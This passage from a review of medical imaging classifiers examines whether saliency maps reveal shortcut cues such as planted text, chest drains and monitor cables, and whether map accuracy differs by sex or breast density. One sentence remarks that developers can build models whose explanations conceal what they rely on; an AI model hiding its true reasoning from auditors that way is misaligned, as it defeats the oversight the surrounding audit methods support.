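The most balanced results came from Attri-Net. Unlike post-hoc methods, it is a classifier that first draws a map for each disease and then bases its prediction only on those maps. In a follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), its developers planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" in images of enlarged hearts, and the words were legible in the network's overall map for that disease. They were also faintly visible in the map for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), although nobody had planted them there. The developers attribute this to the two conditions often occurring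 together. So this kind of map can reveal a cue that nobody was looking for, at least if the cue is text that always appears in the same place. To use it, however, a hospital has to replace its classifier with one of this type.

None of these cues is related to sex. Achara and colleagues came closer to testing for subgroup bias in their chest radiograph experiments, where they planted a link between sex and disease instead of an object. In one training set, 4,975 of the 5,000 radiographs with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) came from women, and 4,975 of the 5,000 without it came from men, so the cue was whatever distinguishes women's radiographs from men's.

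They again compared how the biased network, a balanced one and a sex predictor rank the regions of the image, but this time with a partial correlation. They removed from the rankings of the biased network and the sex predictor whatever the balanced network's ranking could explain, then correlated the remainders. Unrelated rankings give a value near zero, so this measure avoids the built-in correlation of 0.5 that complicated their brain study.

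The correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for ResNet50 networks and 0.76 to 0.80 for InceptionV3 networks. It fell towards zero when the team included more radiographs of men with effusions and of women without them. ResNet50's features still predicted sex almost as well with balanced data (AUROC 0.91) as under the extreme link (0.92), even though only the network trained under the extreme link did badly on the rarer groups. For InceptionV3, the AUROC fell from 0.88 under the extreme link to 0.76 with balanced data.

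This is the best evidence so far that saliency maps can reveal reliance on a sex-linked cue in radiographs. The falling correlation is more convincing than the significance tests, which shuffle the regions as if they were independent. Neighbouring regions are bound to be similar, because a ResNet50 Grad-CAM map has only 49 cells and the software stretches them over a larger number of regions. The planted link was also far stronger than most that occur in practice.

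Knowing where the shortcut was did little to help repair the chest network. Achara and colleagues weakened the features in regions that seemed to carry the shortcut and strengthened those in regions that seemed to carry the disease. In an experiment with celebrity photographs, where ResNet50 had used facial features to predict hair colour, the same method raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 21% to 75%. In the radiographs, the worst-served group's accuracy rose from 26% to 30% with ResNet50 and fell from 35% to 33% with InceptionV3. Such results would be expected if the sex cue is spread across the chest and overlaps with the signs of disease.

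### Why some experiments succeed and others fail

The size and shape of the cue explain much of the difference. A tag is small, sharp and separate from the anatomy, so a map can mark it and a person can recognise it, whereas blur and noise have no clear outline. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish objects such as plasters or rulers from cues without a location, such as a slight change in colour or brightness caused by a different scanner. They add that a cue can lie on top of the disease, so covering it would also remove evidence that the network ought to use.

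An average over all saliency maps will hide a cue that appears in only a few images or changes position. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* instead averages saliency over each kind of object, and its experiments on non-medical images found shortcuts present in only a small fraction of the images. But software has to isolate the cue first. When Adebayo and colleagues tried automatic segmentation on their own images, it picked out the tag as a separate object in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

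The successful experiments also had a reference to compare the saliency map with. Stanley and colleagues had networks trained on the same brains without the bias, Achara and colleagues had a balanced network and a sex predictor, and Cardozo and colleagues had 200 reference networks. The people in the dog-breed study had one network and no reference, as does a hospital that buys a finished product.

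A recent study of chest radiographs illustrates what can go wrong when the output is not tested. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examined a cue that nobody had planted, the text that scanners and hospitals stamp on images. Vision transformers are networks that divide an image into patches and use components called attention heads to set how much weight each patch gets. In one widely used network, a single head concentrated on the top left corner instead of the lungs in 123 of 200 radiographs. When the researchers painted over that corner with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in those images and did not change in the others.

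They then switched the head off in a version of the network trained to diagnose chest disease. Only 10 of the 200 diagnoses changed. The rate was about the same in images where the head had focused on the corner (4.9%) as in the rest (5.2%). Switching off three such heads changed 9.8% and 11.7% of diagnoses in the two groups, respectively. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the text in many places, so removing a few heads is not enough, and that ordinary testing can't detect the problem.

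That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the network attends to the text and makes little use of it. The head behaved this way before the network was trained on radiographs, so it may just respond to sharp contrast in a corner. The painting experiment measured attention to a patch, which does not show that the network relies on it. Painting over the text and counting how many diagnoses change would help decide between the two explanations.

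Pahde and colleagues use maps in a more modest role. Their procedure starts by searching a network's features and explanations for unusual patterns, which a human expert then inspects. If the expert recognises an artefact, for example a pacemaker, the software uses a few images that contain it to find a direction $h$ in the network's internal features $a(x)$ that represents it. Every image then gets a score,

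$$s_{\text{bias}}(x) = h^{\top} a(x),$$

and the expert checks the images with the highest scores and corrects the labels, which improves $h$ in the next round. Only then does the software draw a heat map, and it does so for the bias score instead of the diagnosis. The map shows where the pacemaker is. Whether the diagnosis depends on it is a separate matter, which the team examines by training the network to ignore the artefact and evaluating it again.

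The breast shadow in the pneumonia example falls between the easy and the hard cases. An auditor can suspect it in advance and a radiologist can see it, but it has soft edges, varies from woman to woman, and covers part of the lungs, where pneumonia also appears. The experiments with tags therefore provide little evidence of how well a map would expose it, and the chest experiment by Achara and colleagues suggests that exposing it with a map would require at least two additional networks. It might be simpler to fade the shadow and see whether the prediction changes. Adebayo's team and Sun's team both used tests of this kind, without any map, to establish what their networks relied on.

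## How accurately maps mark disease, and for whom

Hospitals mostly show saliency maps as evidence that a classifier's score is based on the disease. An auditor who compares women's and men's maps therefore needs to know how reliable that evidence is for each group. Localisation is the degree to which a map marks the lesion an expert would outline. It differs from faithfulness, the degree to which a map marks what the classifier used. If a classifier recognises a collapsed lung by the chest drain, a faithful map marks the drain and scores badly on localisation.

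### Replacing the learned weights

The best-known test of saliency methods needs no outlines. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from output to input. A map that looks the same before and after can't be showing what the network learned. In a second version, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

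Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no network. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its attributions became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible. Someone comparing such maps by eye could easily mistake a random network's map for a trained network's.

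The result also depended on how the team measured similarity. Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar as those of guided backpropagation under the structural similarity index (SSIM), the measure also used in the experiments with planted tags.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome of the sanity check depends on the task. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the correct map highlights the digit, and a random network's map may well do the same. If it does, the similarity is not evidence about the method. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the correct map had to differ from a random network's. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the relevant object, while a random network's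 maps highlighted both. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. Chest radiographs are more like the digit images, since every radiograph shows the same organs in roughly the same place.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+c}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c}$$

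where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $c$ is a small constant. For two maps of pure noise the covariance is zero, so the similarity is close to zero and the method passes with top marks. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do well. Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves a good deal of the network's behaviour intact, because the lower layers still respond to the same features. In their own faithfulness test, which blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient methods.

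The choice of similarity measure can change whether a map appears to pass a test against random weights. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports such a case for a medical transformer's built-in map. When the network's weights were randomized, the ranking of the patches partly reversed, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 10.9%, when chance would give 10%. Yet the two maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own looks like a clear failure. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, if one map has the value 1 in the left half and 1.3 in the right half, and another has these values swapped, their cosine similarity is 0.97 even though they rank the halves in opposite order.

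*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the randomisation test as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right if the similarity measure and the task suit the test. A method is useless for an audit if its maps don't depend on the network's weights, but passing the test shows only that the maps depend on those weights in some way.

### Maps against experts' outlines

Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight saliency methods on chest radiographs in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020; journal version 2021). They checked whether the maps mark the disease, change when the network's weights are randomized, agree between two networks of the same design, and agree between networks of different designs. Every method failed at least one of these tests.

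They used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for the first criterion. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the expert's outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights. The AUPRC summarises both over all possible cut-offs for highlighting, and a perfect score is 1. The table compares the maps with a network trained to locate the disease and with the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data, which is the same for every patient.

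| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline, same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which scores image segments instead of pixels, was significantly better than the fixed picture, but it failed the randomisation test on both datasets. Grad-CAM passed that test but marked pneumonia less accurately than the fixed picture. The pneumonia images came from the RSNA collection and the network was an InceptionV3, nearly the same setup Haupt and colleagues used to compare women's and men's maps.

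Guided backpropagation passed the randomisation test in Arun and colleagues' study, although it had failed in 2018 with the same network design. The two tests used different images and different pass marks. To pass in the later study, a map had to change at least as much after randomisation as it would if the image were swapped for another patient's. Maps from two separately trained InceptionV3 networks often agreed poorly, with an SSIM between 0.18 and 0.64 for collapsed lungs, depending on the method.

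A 2022 study compared seven saliency methods with radiologists and produced CheXlocalize, a public set of outlines for ten findings on chest radiographs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference was on average 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its peak fell inside the reference outline 29% less often than the point they chose. Results varied a good deal by finding. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions but more than twice as high for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus).

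The maps were least accurate for small, elongated and irregular findings, and more accurate when the network gave a higher score. If pneumonia patches are smaller or scores are lower in one sex, the maps will tend to be less accurate for that sex, even if the network doesn't treat women and men differently.

The network detected medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers with an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's peak fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases. Some of the misses were probably near misses, because many of these devices are thin and Grad-CAM is coarse. Still, if a network used a chest drain as a shortcut, its map might not clearly show the drain, and an auditor could overlook the shortcut.

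Low localisation scores can also result from how they are measured. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested eleven networks, including two transformers, with five saliency methods. They selected the most salient pixels, as many as the expert's outline contained, and calculated the share that fell inside it. Larger networks did not consistently score higher. For collapsed lungs, the AUROC reached 0.87 but the localisation scores were close to zero. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may use cues outside the outlines, and also note that the outlines are very small.

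Most of the apparent failure is due to the size of the outlines. If a map ranks pixels at random, its average score equals the fraction of the image that the outline covers.

| Images | Outline's share of the image (chance level) | Range of scores | Best score divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.009 to 0.033 | 2.4 |
| COVID-19 and other lung infections | 0.181 | 0.195 to 0.377 | 2.1 |
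| Cats and dogs | 0.297 | 0.293 to 0.458 | 1.5 |

Relative to chance, the best maps of collapsed lungs were no worse than the best maps of pets. The raw scores differ between the two datasets, but most of that difference disappears after correcting for chance. The maps of collapsed lungs were still poor, since 97% of their top pixels lay outside the outline.

### Transformers and models that answer questions

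Many newer medical classifiers are vision transformers, and Grad-CAM must be adapted to work on them. It requires feature maps with a height and a width, whereas a transformer keeps a list of numbers for each image patch and repeatedly mixes information between patches. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a closely related method on transformers and found that most did not fully explain how they had adapted it.

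Wall and colleagues describe six places in a transformer block from which software could take the features, and the map's meaning depends on which one is used. An auditor who reads only that a supplier "used Grad-CAM" therefore doesn't know what the map shows. In the standard design, for example, the diagnosis depends only on the class token, an extra element added to the list of patches. After the last attention step, the patches can no longer influence that token, so their gradients are all exactly zero. A map made from features taken after that step can't show which patches mattered.

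Transformers also have their own maps, such as attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace how information from each patch reaches the output. This map is the same whatever the diagnosis, so a common variant, gradient attention rollout, adds gradients to make it specific to one diagnosis. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared this variant with Grad-CAM on four transformers, using images of blood cells and breast ultrasound. They conclude that Grad-CAM was consistently better, but in their own results it did worse in five of the sixteen comparisons and tied in one.

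Studies like this one use a deletion test, which measures how quickly the network's confidence falls as the most salient patches are removed. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much the result depends on how the patches are removed. They tested seven saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They replaced patches with black, with white or with the darkest value in the scan, or excluded them from the transformer's attention calculation. The table gives the average area under the confidence curve for three of the saliency methods, where lower is better.

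| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Excluded from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no map was clearly better than a random order. The patches were darker than anything in the scans, so they probably disrupted the network wherever they fell. When the team excluded patches from attention instead, all the methods beat random removal. The network was right in only 57% of cases, so the ranking of methods may not hold for more accurate networks, but the problem with black patches probably does. An auditor who used them could report that maps are equally faithful for women and men only because the test doesn't distinguish good maps from random ones. The fill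 colour might also create a sex difference in the results, because a black patch changes a bright area more than a dark one and breast tissue makes part of the chest brighter.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in writing, are a harder case. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) covered each of 256 patches of a chest radiograph in turn, measured how much the model's preference for its answer weakened, and compared the results with the model's attention map, which users often see as the explanation. For three versions of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, the rank correlations were −0.10, −0.05 and −0.17, so if anything, patches with more attention mattered slightly less. On a second dataset the correlations were about +0.06. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of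 the time, so there was hardly any reliance on the image for a map to explain.

Sadanandan and Behzadan contrast these results with two ordinary chest radiograph networks that passed their tests, and conclude that the fault lies with the vision-language models' maps. The contrast is weaker than it seems. The peak of one MedGemma version's gradient-weighted attention map fell inside the radiologists' outline in 39.7% of cases, against 37.5% for Grad-CAM on one of the ordinary networks. The ordinary networks' passes also came from the outline comparison and a test that gradually reveals the image, not from the patch-by-patch comparison that the MedGemma models failed. The negative finding about attention does not depend on this contrast, however, so comparing such a model's attention maps for women and men would reveal very little about why its answers differ.

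All these tests assume that nobody has tampered with the explanation, but developers can build a model whose explanations conceal what it relies on.

### Unequal explanation quality

Average accuracy can hide a difference between groups. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* describes a hypothetical diagnostic model that relies on the name of the hospital. The explanations for men reveal this, so doctors distrust the model and use their own judgement. The explanations for women wrongly point to fever and heart rate, so doctors accept the model's mistakes. The model is equally flawed for both sexes, but the explanations harm only the women. In the study's experiments on tables of data, differences between groups were most prominent in fidelity (how accurately the explanation represents the model) and sparsity (how few variables it uses). These differences were more likely when the model was complex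 and non-linear.

Balagopalan and colleagues found fidelity gaps of up to 7% between groups. They tried to close the gaps by giving the groups equal weight when fitting the explanation, or by giving extra weight to the group with the worst fit. This narrowed the gaps in some datasets but did not remove them. In a simulation, larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences between groups in how accurately people made decisions with the explanations.

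Such gaps can come from the data rather than the explanation method. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, simulated data with controlled differences between groups. The gaps grew when the groups had different distributions of the input variables, when the same inputs predicted different outcomes in each group, and when the data left out a relevant variable. The effect was stronger for neural networks than for linear models. All three conditions can occur in medical data on women and men.

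The disadvantaged group does not always get the worse explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, warns of "double jeopardy" for groups that already face biased predictions, but in the image study it cites, the Grad-CAM maps were less accurate for men.

### Mammograms of dense and other breasts

The most thorough comparison of map accuracy between patient groups concerns breast density. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do, so it can hide them. Jaheen asked whether saliency maps locate cancers less accurately in dense breasts and, if so, why.

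The main analysis covers 1,345 mammogram views from 751 patients. Each view has an outlined cancer, and 632 show dense breasts. Jaheen trained three convolutional networks of different designs to tell malignant from benign lesions, and explained each view with networks that had not been trained on that patient. The maps came from Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and a version of occlusion that blurred a small window instead of covering it with grey. The networks did worse in dense breasts, with an average AUROC of 0.755 against 0.820.

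Jaheen scored each map in two ways. The pointing game counts a hit if the map's highest point lies within 5 mm of the lesion. A randomly placed point would also hit sometimes, and the chance level is the area of the lesion with its 5 mm margin divided by the area of the breast. The energy lift is the logarithm of the ratio that corrected the in-lung shares for lung size in the pneumonia example, and here it compares lesion pixels with pixels elsewhere in the breast. If $E$ is the lesion's share of the saliency and $\pi$ its share of the breast's area, then

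$$\text{energy lift} = \log_2 \frac{E/\pi}{(1-E)/(1-\pi)}$$

The score is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds ratio. A uniform map scores 0 whatever the size of the lesion. If a lesion covers 2% of the breast and gets 10% of the saliency, the odds ratio is 5.4, or 2.4 bits. If another lesion covers 4% and gets 16%, the odds ratio is 4.6, or 2.2 bits, so the second map is slightly worse even though its lesion gets a larger share of the saliency.

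In the table, negative numbers mean that the maps were worse in dense breasts. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Measure | Method | Crude gap | Gap after adjusting for case mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy lift, bits | Grad-CAM | −0.86 (−1.23 to −0.51) | −0.15 (−0.53 to 0.23) |
| | Integrated Gradients | −0.62 (−0.80 to −0.45) | 0.10 (−0.14 to 0.35) |
| | Occlusion | −1.27 (−1.72 to −0.84) | −0.56 (−1.00 to −0.12) |
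| Hits per 100 cancers | Grad-CAM | −14.1 (−19.3 to −9.2) | −7.6 (−12.4 to −2.0) |
| | Integrated Gradients | −10.4 (−14.9 to −5.9) | −3.7 (−8.5 to 1.3) |
| | Occlusion | −12.7 (−17.4 to −8.1) | −6.8 (−11.3 to −1.9) |

The gaps are large before adjustment. Grad-CAM's peak hit 44% of the cancers in dense breasts and 58% of those in other breasts. Its crude gap of −0.86 bits means the ratio of lesion to background saliency was 45% lower in dense breasts. A random point would hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so the chance hit rate does not explain the difference in hits.

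The adjusted gaps come from a regression that compares cases similar in lesion type and size, breast size, view angle and a few other factors. These factors explained about half or more of each gap, and lesion type mattered most. Calcifications scored 1.81 bits lower than solid lumps and were 27 percentage points more common among the cancers in dense breasts, which by itself would produce a gap of roughly half a bit.

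#### How the regression changes the answer

In the main analysis, only occlusion kept a significant gap in energy lift. That result depends on how the regression adjusts for lesion type. It uses one adjustment for all three methods, which assumes that a calcification lowers each method's score by the same number of bits. Suppose calcifications actually lower the score by 3 bits for occlusion and 1 bit for Integrated Gradients, and density itself has no effect. Because the dense group has 27 percentage points more calcifications, its average falls by 0.81 bits for occlusion and 0.27 for Integrated Gradients. A shared adjustment of 2 bits adds 0.54 back to both, which leaves a false gap of −0.27 bits for occlusion and +0.27 for Integrated Gradients.

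Jaheen's adjusted gaps lean in exactly these directions, and a statistical test clearly favoured adjusting each method separately. After separate adjustment, the gaps were −0.17 bits for Grad-CAM, −0.19 for Integrated Gradients and −0.24 for occlusion, and none was significant. Jaheen added this analysis after the main one and labels it exploratory. The model with separate adjustments still looks better, and its results make it doubtful that occlusion has a special problem.

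Most of occlusion's gap also came from one of the three networks, EfficientNet, where it was −1.19 bits. The share of this network's occlusion maps with no positive saliency on the lesion was 17 percentage points higher in dense breasts than in other breasts. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Jaheen mixes 1% of a uniform map into every map, which gives these cases a score of about −6.7 bits. If they would otherwise have scored around 0, they alone would add a gap of about 1.2 bits. Mixing in 0.1% instead would lower their score to about −10 bits and raise the added gap to 1.7 bits. An average in bits can therefore depend heavily on how the auditor treats maps that miss the lesion completely, a problem the pointing game avoids.

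When Jaheen retrained the networks with two other random seeds, the adjusted Grad-CAM gaps varied about as much between seeds as between network designs. The standard deviation was 0.19 bits in both cases, larger than the average adjusted gap of 0.15 bits, so an audit of a single trained network could easily have found a small gap in either direction.

#### Confounder or step on the path

Adjusting for lesion type is fair only if lesion type is a confounder, a factor that differs between the groups for reasons other than density and also affects the score. But density may influence which cancers radiologists find. If dense tissue hides lumps better than it hides calcifications, a larger share of the cancers found in dense breasts will appear as calcifications. Density then worsens the maps partly through lesion type, so adjusting for lesion type removes part of the effect the study is meant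 to measure.

Jaheen therefore ran another exploratory model that adjusts only for factors that density can't have caused, namely breast size, the angle of the view and a marker of how the image was acquired. The Grad-CAM gap in this model was −0.51 bits (−0.90 to −0.12), compared with −0.15 in the main model. Both gaps are legitimate estimates. The smaller one is between women with similar cancers, while the larger one includes the effect of density on which cancers end up in the data. Neither covers cancers that dense tissue hid completely, because every image in the study contains a lesion that a radiologist found.

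Adding the network's accuracy on each view to the main model changed little. Adding lesion visibility removed most of the remaining gap for occlusion maps. Density makes lesions harder to see, so visibility is probably also part of how density affects the gap.

#### Image, network or map

A gap in map accuracy between subgroups can arise because the lesion stands out less in one group's images, because the network uses the lesion less, or because the map poorly reflects what the network uses. Jaheen used three controls to separate these possibilities.

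The first is a map made without any network, by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a slightly blurred one, which leaves small bright spots. It scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so lesions stand out less there. All three saliency methods had larger crude gaps, but after correction for the number of tests, only occlusion's gap was significantly larger.

For the second control, Jaheen replaced the learned weights with random ones, as in the 2018 test, and the gap between the groups disappeared. Crude gaps were larger in the trained networks than in the random ones, by 0.84 bits for Grad-CAM and, in the one design tested, by 0.67 bits for Integrated Gradients. This is a better use of randomisation than using it to pass or fail the whole method, because it tests the specific finding the auditor wants to report. The result also shows that brightness and anatomy alone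 do not create the gap.

The third control tests how much the networks relied on the lesion. Filling in the lesion lowered the score less in dense breasts, with a difference of 0.34 on the logit scale before adjustment and 0.24 after it. The adjusted figure is exploratory, and its interval only just excludes zero. If it is right, part of the gap in map accuracy comes from the networks, which used the lesion less in dense breasts, so a faithful map should put less saliency on it. A map that misses the cancer may therefore be an accurate map of a classifier that relies too little on the lesion.

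Jaheen recommends that audits report, for each network, the crude gap, the gap adjusted only for clear confounders, and the fully adjusted gap, along with all three controls. The evidence comes from one set of digitised film mammograms, and it is unclear how well the numbers would hold for modern digital ones, but the recommendation doesn't depend on those numbers.

### The same audit for women and men

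An auditor could apply most of this procedure to the pneumonia classifier. Using the experts' boxes in the RSNA images, the auditor could calculate the energy lift and run the pointing game for patients who have pneumonia. The controls require only the images and the network.

The auditor should decide which factors to adjust for before fitting the model, since Jaheen's Grad-CAM gap more than tripled when the list of factors changed. The direction of the X-ray beam is a reasonable confounder to adjust for, because radiographers often image very sick patients in bed, from the front, and the share of such patients may differ between women and men in a given dataset. Breast tissue over the lungs is a step on the path from sex to the map, so adjusting for it would hide the effect that the auditor suspects. The severity of the pneumonia could be a confounder, if it differs between the sexes by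 chance or by hospital, or a step on that path, if one sex gets a radiograph later in the illness.

Sample size is another obstacle. The classifier detected pneumonia in only about 200 patients of each sex. If about half of the maps in each group hit the target, the 95% interval for the difference would be roughly 10 percentage points either way. A test that size could not distinguish Jaheen's adjusted Grad-CAM gap of 7.6 points from chance.

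This method also cannot assess the false alarms that prompted the audit. These patients have no pneumonia, so no expert can draw the region that a correct map should mark. An auditor can still compare their maps with the outline of the lungs or the breast.

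## Experiments on the causes of sex gaps in chest X-ray models

To find out why a classifier does worse for one sex, researchers have to change the suspected cause and check whether the gap changes with it. Researchers suspected breast tissue early on, and Haupt and colleagues also list it among the possible reasons for their map difference. Breast tissue absorbs X-rays, which leaves the lungs behind it underexposed. Ferrante and Echeveste note that the breast shadow can also hide an opacity from human readers, and that radiologists often examine the bases of the lungs less effectively in women.

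Larrazabal and colleagues had found that for some diseases, including collapsed lung, even networks trained only on women did worse on women than on men. A shortage of female training images can't explain that gap, which gave researchers another reason to suspect anatomy.

### Cropping out the breasts

In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation on two public datasets, the NIH collection (30,850 patients) and CheXpert (64,224 patients). Some patients had a single radiograph and one had 184, so the team kept one image per patient. They chose an image with the disease if there was one, partly because the software that labeled the images can wrongly mark a report of "no change from previous" as healthy.

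Researchers trained networks on equally sized datasets that were 0%, 50% or 100% female, and repeated this on ten random splits. If the composition of the training data fully explained the sex gaps, the networks would be more accurate for whichever sex dominated the training set. For most combinations of disease and dataset, this did not happen. In the NIH data, the networks detected collapsed lungs more accurately in men even when every training image came from a woman. In CheXpert, they were more accurate in women. If breast tissue were the main cause, accuracy should have been lower for women in both datasets.

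The team then cropped the lower two fifths off every image, which removed the breasts. AUROC fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap between them remained. Finally, they trained networks on one dataset and tested them on images from the other. For collapsed lung, large sex gaps appeared only when the test images came from the NIH, whichever dataset the network was trained on. Weng and colleagues conclude that something specific to each dataset drives the gaps, such as label errors, image quality or other differences between the patients.

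The crop also removes the lower lungs, so the experiment can't show whether breast tissue matters for diseases that appear there. The study measured only AUROC, so it would have missed a uniform rise in women's scores, which would add false alarms at a shared threshold. The experiment makes breast tissue an unlikely main cause of the AUROC gaps, but breast tissue could still have caused the 18 extra false alarms in the pneumonia example.

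### How slice discovery led to chest drains

If the patient records don't contain the cause, an auditor can't simply compare patients with and without it. Slice discovery methods search for it by grouping images that have similar features and checking which groups the classifier handles badly. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, applied such a method to classifiers for collapsed lung, using the same two datasets. It has four steps:

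1. The software takes the classifier's last internal features for each image, because the final layer uses nothing else.
2. A small added layer, trained on the same diagnosis, compresses the features to 128 numbers. Common alternatives ignore the diagnosis and may discard what matters for it.
3. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds, sorts the images into groups, or slices. It does this separately for patients with and without the disease.
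4. The software ranks the slices by Brier score, the average squared distance between the classifier's score $p_i$ and the true label $y_i$:

$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A healthy patient with a score of 0.8 contributes 0.64 to the sum, and one with a score of 0.1 contributes 0.01. AUROC would not work here because it compares ill patients with healthy ones, and each slice contains only one of the two. To avoid picking a small slice that did badly by chance, the team resampled each slice many times, compared the slices at the favourable end of their resampled ranges, and chose the worst.

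The best and worst slices differed in how many images showed a chest drain, which raised the suspicion that the models were using drains as a shortcut for detecting collapsed lungs. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.940 in images with drains and 0.770 in images without. Olesen and colleagues found that images with a drain scored higher in both datasets, in both sexes, and whether or not the lung had collapsed.

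Drains were also unequally common in women and men:

| Images with a chest drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, collapsed lung | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, collapsed lung | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no collapsed lung | 23.0% | 14.7% |

A short calculation shows how this could create a sex gap. Imagine a classifier that looks only for the drain. If $q_1$ is the share of ill patients with a drain and $q_0$ is the share of healthy ones, and ties count as half, then

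$$AUROC = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{q_1-q_0}{2}$$

With the CheXpert shares, this gives 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women. In the NIH data, drain labels exist only for patients with a collapsed lung. If drains were equally common among men and women without a collapsed lung, the figure for men would be about 0.03 higher than for women. Both gaps are in the directions that Weng and colleagues had found and could not explain. A real classifier also uses signs of disease, so the sizes of the gaps would differ.

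Olesen and colleagues tested the drain explanation on CheXpert by changing the test set. With the test set's original mix of drains, AUROC differed significantly between women and men (p < 0.001). After they equalised the share of drains in both sexes, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). They conclude that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the gap.

This is much better evidence than a correlation, but it has weaknesses. The gap may remain even though it is no longer statistically significant, and the ten training splits used in the test overlap, so they aren't independent. Patients with drains also differ from other patients, for example in how ill they are, and equalising drains would partly equalise those differences too. Erasing the drains from the images and scoring the images again would separate the effect of the drains from the effect of these other differences.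 The drain labels came partly from non-experts, and the team mentions that two sets of labels for the NIH images disagree substantially about how common drains are.

For atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, the same method turned up a cue that nobody had reported. The team noticed cables from heart monitors in many images and labelled 100 images from each of four slices:

| Slices for atelectasis | Cables in the best slice | Cables in the worst slice |
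|---|---|---|
| Patients with atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| Patients without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

One would expect this pattern if the network treats a cable as a sign of disease. Olesen and colleagues suggest that cables may explain the sex gap for atelectasis, but they did not repeat the test with equal shares of cables, so this remains a hypothesis.

Newer models still use the drain shortcut. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested networks that learn from pairs of images and text. All but one detected collapsed lungs better when a drain was present, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted AUPRC. Some of this difference may not come from the shortcut, since a large collapse is easier to see and more likely to need a drain.

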